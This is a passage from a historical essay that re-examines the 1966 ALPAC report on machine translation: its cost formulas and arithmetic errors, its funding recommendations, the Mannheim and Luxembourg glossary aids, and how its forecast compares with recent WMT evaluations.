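The committee also calculated the result for larger readerships and made some mistakes. For 80 readers it printed a loss of $40.13, but the formula gives $50.03. The scanned page has the same figure, and the National Academy of Sciences had not corrected it by the third printing, in December 1967. For 175 readers the printed loss is $127.03 and should be $126.03. The second error was the committee's and not the typesetter's, because the committee used the wrong figure to calculate a total loss of $1,257,597 a year. These errors don't affect the conclusion. The hourly rate is also about 10 percent too high, since $12,000 divided by 220 working days is about $55 a day, not $60. Rounding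 in the reading times partly offsets this, and correcting both moves the break-even point only to between 18 and 19 readers.

The choice of reading times matters much more. The committee could have used Orr and Small's result, that readers of raw output were 21 percent slower. *Comprehensibility of Machine-aided Translations of Russian Scientific Documents* (Orr and Small, 1967) shows that this was a drop in speed. Physics readers needed 27 percent more time, which puts the break-even point at about 64 readers. Treating the figure as 21 percent more time would raise it to about 83. The published times include answering questions, so the difference in reading alone was probably larger.

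Another mistake favored machine translation. The costs in the formula are per 1,000 Russian words, but the reading times are per 1,000 English words. Since the English text is 35 percent longer, each reader loses more time than the formula counts.

The committee calculated only the first row below. The others are recalculations with its formula.

| Assumption | Break-even number of readers |
|---|---|
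| Committee's figures | 17–18 |
| Reading times adjusted for the longer English text | 12–13 |
| Raw output takes 21 percent longer to read | 83 |
| Raw output takes 27 percent longer to read | 64 |
| 27 percent longer, adjusted for the longer English text | 47 |

All of these are well below 175, the number the committee used for most documents. That figure was the number of copies one agency routinely made of translations from open literature, which were about 90 percent of the total. The committee assumed that each copy had one reader who read the whole document, even though it had just discussed at length its concern about translations that nobody read.

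The assumption also contradicts the committee's own example. The imaginary agency has 50 analysts who each read 1,000 words a day, which is just enough for one person to read each of its 11 million words a year. The $1.26 million loss depends on nine tenths of those words having 175 readers each. At 1,000 words a day, that would take nearly 7,900 analysts. With one reader per document, the formula gives a saving of about $145,000 a year from raw machine translation.

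The comparison also left out factors that would have counted against the machine. The formula includes the time readers lose but not what they misunderstand, and Orr and Small had found that readers understood less of machine translations. JPRS's price included overhead, while the machine's did not. The committee also thought the fairest comparison was with an equally rough human translation, which would have been cheaper than JPRS's. In one experiment, interpreters dictated a translation of the minutes of a UN Security Council meeting in 9.7 hours, while a careful translation took 37.6 hours and was scarcely better. The committee had no price for dictated translation and doubted that it would work as well for texts full of formulas and charts, so it compared the machine with JPRS instead.

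ALPAC's advice on excess translation also weakens its case against raw output. The committee wanted agencies to do more of their translation on request, for people who needed a particular article, and such articles are likely to have few readers. It accepted that machine translation might be economical for them but thought there would be too few to justify a computer facility. Oak Ridge did not need a separate facility, because it ran its translations on a computer it already used for other work. Kertesz's remark about cost suggests that the translations were still not cheap at first, though by 1977 Jordan and colleagues were calling them inexpensive. FTD's readers also came to accept raw output. The US Air Force group reported in 1976 that about half of FTD's translated pages went out unedited, at a direct cost of $8.63 per 1,000 words, compared with $36.00 for finished human translation.

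## What the committee wanted funded instead, and what followed

### The forecast

ALPAC's advice on research depended partly on how soon machine translation was likely to improve. The committee saw "no immediate or predictable prospect of useful machine translation". It conceded that no one could rule out a sudden success but considered one very unlikely.

The committee based its position mainly on the record of the previous decade. Witnesses from industry were not hopeful either. J. C. R. Licklider of IBM and Paul Garvin of Bunker-Ramo told the committee they would not advise their companies to start a translation service. Gilbert King said Itek planned to start one, but with posteditors. According to Titus, a translation center that Itek opened in New York closed after a few months.

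In an appendix on dictated translation, the committee also gave its view of what was going wrong. It observed that a person who has grasped the meaning of a passage goes almost directly to grammatical English and then polishes it, whereas a machine worked its way "through successive choices among ungrammatical versions". In a 1964 paper that the committee quoted, Victor Yngve of MIT wrote that the field had met a "semantic barrier" and that machine translation would be adequate only when the machine could "understand" the text, a word he insisted he meant literally. The choice between "onion" and "bow" is a small example of the problem. Yngve was confident that automatic translation would one day be economical because computers were improving rapidly.

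This evidence supports the word "predictable" better than any particular timetable. No one who spoke to the committee had a method for giving a machine that kind of understanding, so no one could say when it would come, and the committee did not offer a date.

### Linguistics as a science

The committee's first recommendation was to fund computational linguistics, including work on parsing, sentence generation, meaning and statistics. Translation experiments, with or without machines, were still eligible. The committee wanted people who understood modern linguistics to judge the proposals on scientific merit rather than any foreseeable benefit to practical translation. Scientific merit was the first of its two grounds for funding, and it had declined to apply that ground to machine translation itself.

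The committee's main example of what computers had done for linguistics was parsing, or working out the grammatical structure of a sentence. In the chapter *Automatic Language Processing and Computational Linguistics*, it wrote that ten years earlier most linguists had believed that syntax consisted of features such as word order, word endings, prepositions and punctuation, and that most ordinary sentences had only one possible structure. Computer parsing had shown that these two beliefs were inconsistent.

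Readers of "She watched the man with the telescope" usually settle on one meaning and don't notice that either the woman or the man could have the telescope. A program that tries every combination of rules in its grammar finds a structure for each meaning. When researchers ran such programs on ordinary text, using grammars built from the visible features linguists had relied on, they found ambiguities that readers had missed. Linguists then had to either accept that ordinary sentences were often ambiguous or look for structure beneath those features.

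The committee gave no figures for how common these ambiguities were. Appendix 19 of its report refers readers to a 1964 computer analysis of the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, which used a parser named partly after committee member Anthony Oettinger.

The main text and the appendix also differ on how much credit computers deserved for changes in linguistics. In the main text, the committee doubted that the "revolution in linguistics" would have been extensive or significant without work on machine translation and parsing. In the appendix, it wrote that the most dramatic changes came from Noam Chomsky and similar thinkers, whose work had little direct connection with computers. Hutchins writes that the main text's claim would certainly be disputed today.

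The committee's better argument for funding was that linguists needed computers to test their theories. This argument holds whether or not machine translation had caused the revolution. A grammar is a set of rules meant to produce the sentences of a language. A linguist can check one by having a computer generate random sentences from it, as Yngve had done, or by running it on real text and inspecting the structures it assigns. Both methods require far more sentences than anyone could work through by hand.

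### The 1966 letter

Harvey Brooks, chairman of the Committee on Science and Public Policy, explained in a letter of 27 July 1966 that the Academy's reviewers worried the report might unintentionally give readers a reason to end support for computational linguistics as well as machine translation. Pierce therefore supplied a statement of what the field needed, and the Academy printed it at the front of the report.

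Pierce proposed that the National Science Foundation spend $2.5 million to $3 million a year on four or five research centers, at $600,000 or $700,000 each. He argued that the centers had to be large because small experiments and "miniature models of language" had been seriously deceptive. A grammar that works with a few hundred words may fail with a full dictionary, as the 1954 demonstration had shown. The money would fund only research, not work on immediate practical applications.

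This was more than the government had been spending. By ALPAC's count, all agencies together had spent an average of about $2 million a year on machine translation and related research. The NSF's 1964 grants, listed in Appendix 16, come to about $1.5 million, and some probably covered more than one year. Pierce was therefore asking the NSF to spend at least nearly twice as much on a field whose main practical goal his committee had just judged out of reach.

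The committee had a stake in this field, since David Hays and the executive secretary, A. Hood Roberts, were both computational linguists. Brooks's committee gave the proposal only a limited endorsement. It thought the NSF should see Pierce's statement but had not weighed the program against the foundation's other work.

### Better human translation

The second recommendation was a list of nine kinds of work on practical translation, which fall into three groups:

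- **Measuring quality and cost.** The committee wanted practical tests of translation quality, comparisons of the different sources of translation, and comparisons of the speed and cost of different machine aids.
- **Reducing waste and delay.** It wanted studies of whether anyone read the translations, where the delays arose, and how the whole process worked.
- **Giving translators better tools.** It wanted ways to speed up human translation, mechanized editing and production, and better reference works. These could include glossaries that researchers had compiled for machine translation.

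The list follows closely from the committee's evidence. For example, preparing the final pages was FTD's largest cost, so better production methods could save more than better translation programs. About 200 computers were already in use or on order in the printing business worldwide. The committee expected larger industries to pay for developing that technology, as well as machines that could read printed text.

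The committee did not put a price on the nine items. It said only that the government should spend the money "hardheadedly" on realistic, fairly short-range goals. It thought machine-aided translation most needed "good engineering".

### How the machine aids worked

ALPAC knew of two working systems that helped human translators, and both dealt with technical terms. One was at the West German armed forces' translation agency in Mannheim. A translator read an English text and underlined the terms he wanted in German. An operator punched those terms onto cards, usually removing plural and other endings so that the terms matched the dictionary. The computer then printed a glossary for that text, with the German equivalents in the order in which the translator needed them. It could produce three or four glossaries in about ten minutes.

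A test run in February 1965 showed some of the limits. The computer did not find "travelling-wave maser" because its dictionary had "traveling-wave maser". It missed other terms because of punching errors or gaps in the dictionary, even though the agency had compiled a small dictionary specially for the test. It also gave some equivalents that did not fit the context. In a passage about what destroyers could do, it printed the German for a weather buoy for "weather beacon", when the text called for a weather station or weather ship. In its own report, the agency warned translators not to accept the output blindly.

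The European Coal and Steel Community in Luxembourg had a system that showed terms in context. The translator again underlined the difficult words, but an operator punched in the whole sentence. The computer searched a store of earlier sentences for those that shared the most words with the new one, and printed the closest matches with their translations, so the translator could see how someone had handled the term before. New queries enlarged the store, so good matches became more likely with use.

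Hutchins calls the Luxembourg system the precursor of Eurodicautom, the European institutions' later term bank, a shared database of technical terms in several languages. The system also resembles translation memory, software that stores translated sentences and offers the closest match when a similar one comes up. The main difference is that Luxembourg's translators consulted old sentences to find the right term, whereas translation memory also lets translators reuse the old translation. The resemblance does not prove that later designers copied the Luxembourg system, but the committee had picked out an approach that became standard.

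### The Mannheim trial

The best evidence for these aids was a small trial at Mannheim. Two translators, neither a specialist in the subject, translated the same English technical text into German. One had ordinary dictionaries, reference books and access to experts, while the other had only a glossary of the technical terms in the text. They then swapped methods for a second text, so that a difference in ability would not decide the result. Two more translators repeated the procedure with two other texts.

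Translators using conventional aids took 50 to 86 percent longer than those using the glossary, averaging 66 percent longer. Those using the glossary also made a third fewer errors.

The trial tested an ideal glossary, which listed "all and only" the technical terms in the text. The February test run shows that the computer could not yet reliably supply one. The trial is therefore good evidence that translators lose a great deal of time looking up terms, but weaker evidence of how much of that time the Mannheim computer would save.

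ALPAC then overstated the result in its cost estimates, which assumed that machine aids would save about 50 percent of a translator's time. If conventional work takes 166 minutes and work with a glossary takes 100, the glossary saves about 40 percent. In the best result in the trial, conventional work took 86 percent more time, which means a saving of 46 percent. The Mannheim developers had written that productivity could rise by more than 50 percent, and the committee may have confused this with a 50 percent saving in time.

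Luxembourg's figures do not support the assumption either. J. A. Bachrach, the head of its terminology bureau, estimated that translators spent at least 25 percent of their time on terminology, and up to 75 percent when a document was difficult. The computer could not save all of that time, because translators still had to mark the terms and read the results.

The error affects the committee's cost comparison. For its imaginary agency, the committee put machine-aided translation at $314,655 a year, counting half the cost of in-house translators' time plus proofreading and the preparation of final pages. If the saving in translators' time is 40 percent instead of half, the total rises to about $340,500. That is only some $5,700 less than the committee's estimate for outside contractors, and much more than the cost of using JPRS. The $340,500 still excludes the computer, the keypunch operators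 and the people who compile the dictionary.

The committee knew it was leaving out these costs. It said it lacked the actual figures for either system, and it thought the translations' better quality would probably offset the modest extra expense. But it also rated their quality "excellent", the only such rating in its table, and so counted the same benefit twice. It rated in-house translation "good", and JPRS and postedited machine translation "fair".

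The committee had tested machine translations on Carroll's scales, but no one had done the same for machine-aided translations. For those, the committee had only the error counts from Mannheim, which show that the glossary improved the translators' work but not how good that work was. The counts also came from English-to-German translation, while the cost estimate was for Russian-to-English.

Despite these criticisms, the case for developing glossaries and term banks was strong. A saving of 40 percent, even under ideal conditions, is far more than the roughly 5 percent that postediting saved in the committee's own trial. But the committee had no good basis for telling agencies that such aids would give them excellent translations at a lower price than contractors charged.

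### What the agencies did

The NSF followed the advice most closely. By March 1967, according to Titus, its Office of Science Information Service had dropped all direct support for machine translation. The NSF moved computational linguistics to its Division of Social Sciences, where Murray Aborn reviewed the existing projects one by one. The NSF renewed the University of Pennsylvania's project for two years. The Office of Science Information Service remained responsible for improving translation practice, including with machine aids where they proved practical.

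The effect on the other sponsors was less clear. The CIA was rumored in Washington to have accepted the recommendations, but no one outside the agency knew whether it had. The Army reported little effect, and the Navy was considering cuts mainly because Congress wanted it to do less research. The Air Force, the largest sponsor, had hardly changed its program. It was still paying for work at Bunker-Ramo, IBM, RAND, Informatics and the University of Texas, and Zbigniew Pankowicz, who directed the program, said that machine translation remained the ultimate goal. But defense officials complained that the publicity made the work harder to justify to their superiors.

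There is no sign that the NSF created the four or five large centers. Neither Titus nor Hutchins, whose account came thirty years later, reports any. Titus doubted that there were enough computational linguists to staff them, and the project-by-project reviews he describes are quite different from the program Pierce had proposed. The NSF could have funded a center later, but its known response was to move existing work rather than expand it on the scale Pierce wanted.

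Some machine translation projects lasted well into the 1970s. Hutchins records that Wayne State University's continued until 1972 and the University of Texas's until 1975, and that the German company Siemens paid to revive the Texas project in 1978. Others had ended before ALPAC reported. The projects at the universities of Washington and Michigan stopped in 1962 and Harvard's in 1964, while Georgetown received no funding after 1963. The report therefore sped up a decline that had already begun. Its more lasting effect was probably on the field's reputation, since Hutchins recalls that for years an interest in machine translation was "almost shameful".

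The Air Force later paid for another assessment, Lehmann and Stachowitz's *Feasibility Study on Fully Automatic High Quality Translation*, in the early 1970s. They drew on 20 consultants and recommended further research on machine translation. They found that computers were no longer a major obstacle and that the essential remaining problem was language, which was close to what Yngve had told ALPAC. But they were much more optimistic and expected quality translations "in the near future". They also had a stake in the recommendation, because they ran the Texas project.

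The study tends to support ALPAC on machine aids. Pankowicz, who evaluated the study for the Air Force, explained that it excluded computerized dictionary look-up because such look-up was already well within the state of the art. That fits the committee's view that machine aids needed engineering more than research.

### How the forecast has fared

ALPAC's forecast was at first more accurate than competing forecasts. R. Ross Macdonald of Georgetown told Titus in 1967 that a group as advanced as his could have freely usable machine translation in four or five years for $150,000 a year. No such general system appeared in that time, and what the Texas study predicted for the "near future" was also slow to arrive. But the committee was too pessimistic about rougher translation, as the use of raw output at Oak Ridge and later at FTD showed.

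Useful machine translation now exists, even by the committee's strict definition, and it often surpasses human work. The evidence comes from the annual Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), which compares systems on new texts. *Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova et al., 2025) reports how professional annotators judged translations of news, fiction, speech, social media posts and other material, much of it chosen for its difficulty. Human translations were in the top-ranked group for only 6 of 15 language pairs. The best system overall was Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general-purpose language model. *REBEAL* (2026), which draws on human error annotations from several years of WMT, likewise concludes that human reference translations are no longer the best.

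The committee wanted linguists to write detailed grammars and theories of meaning and to test them by computer. Progress came by a different route, and today's language models learn from enormous amounts of text, without grammars written by linguists.

The standing of postediting has also changed. ALPAC thought it would waste a good translator's skills, but WMT (2026) took the reference translations for its evaluation task from machine output that people had postedited or that software had selected and checked. *FACET at WMT 2026 Automated Translation Quality Evaluation Task* (Kim, Park and Kim, 2026) reports that an automatic judge gave human postediting the best average rank of any entry, 1.3, while human translation from scratch averaged 13.3. The judge was a language model, and Kim, Park and Kim acknowledge that it may favor translations that stay close to the original's structure. The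 result also doesn't show whether postediting saves time.

Technical terms remain difficult. Kocmi and colleagues list specialized terminology, nonstandard writing and grammatical gender among the weaknesses of leading systems. FAU's *Overview of the SIGTURK 2026 Shared Task* (2026) summarizes a comparison on English-to-Turkish scientific texts, in which models were well behind human experts at following expert terminology. The program in Machine Translate's *WMT26* includes a paper on WMT's terminology task whose title places the main difficulty in finding the terms rather than using them, and at Mannheim finding them was the translator's job.
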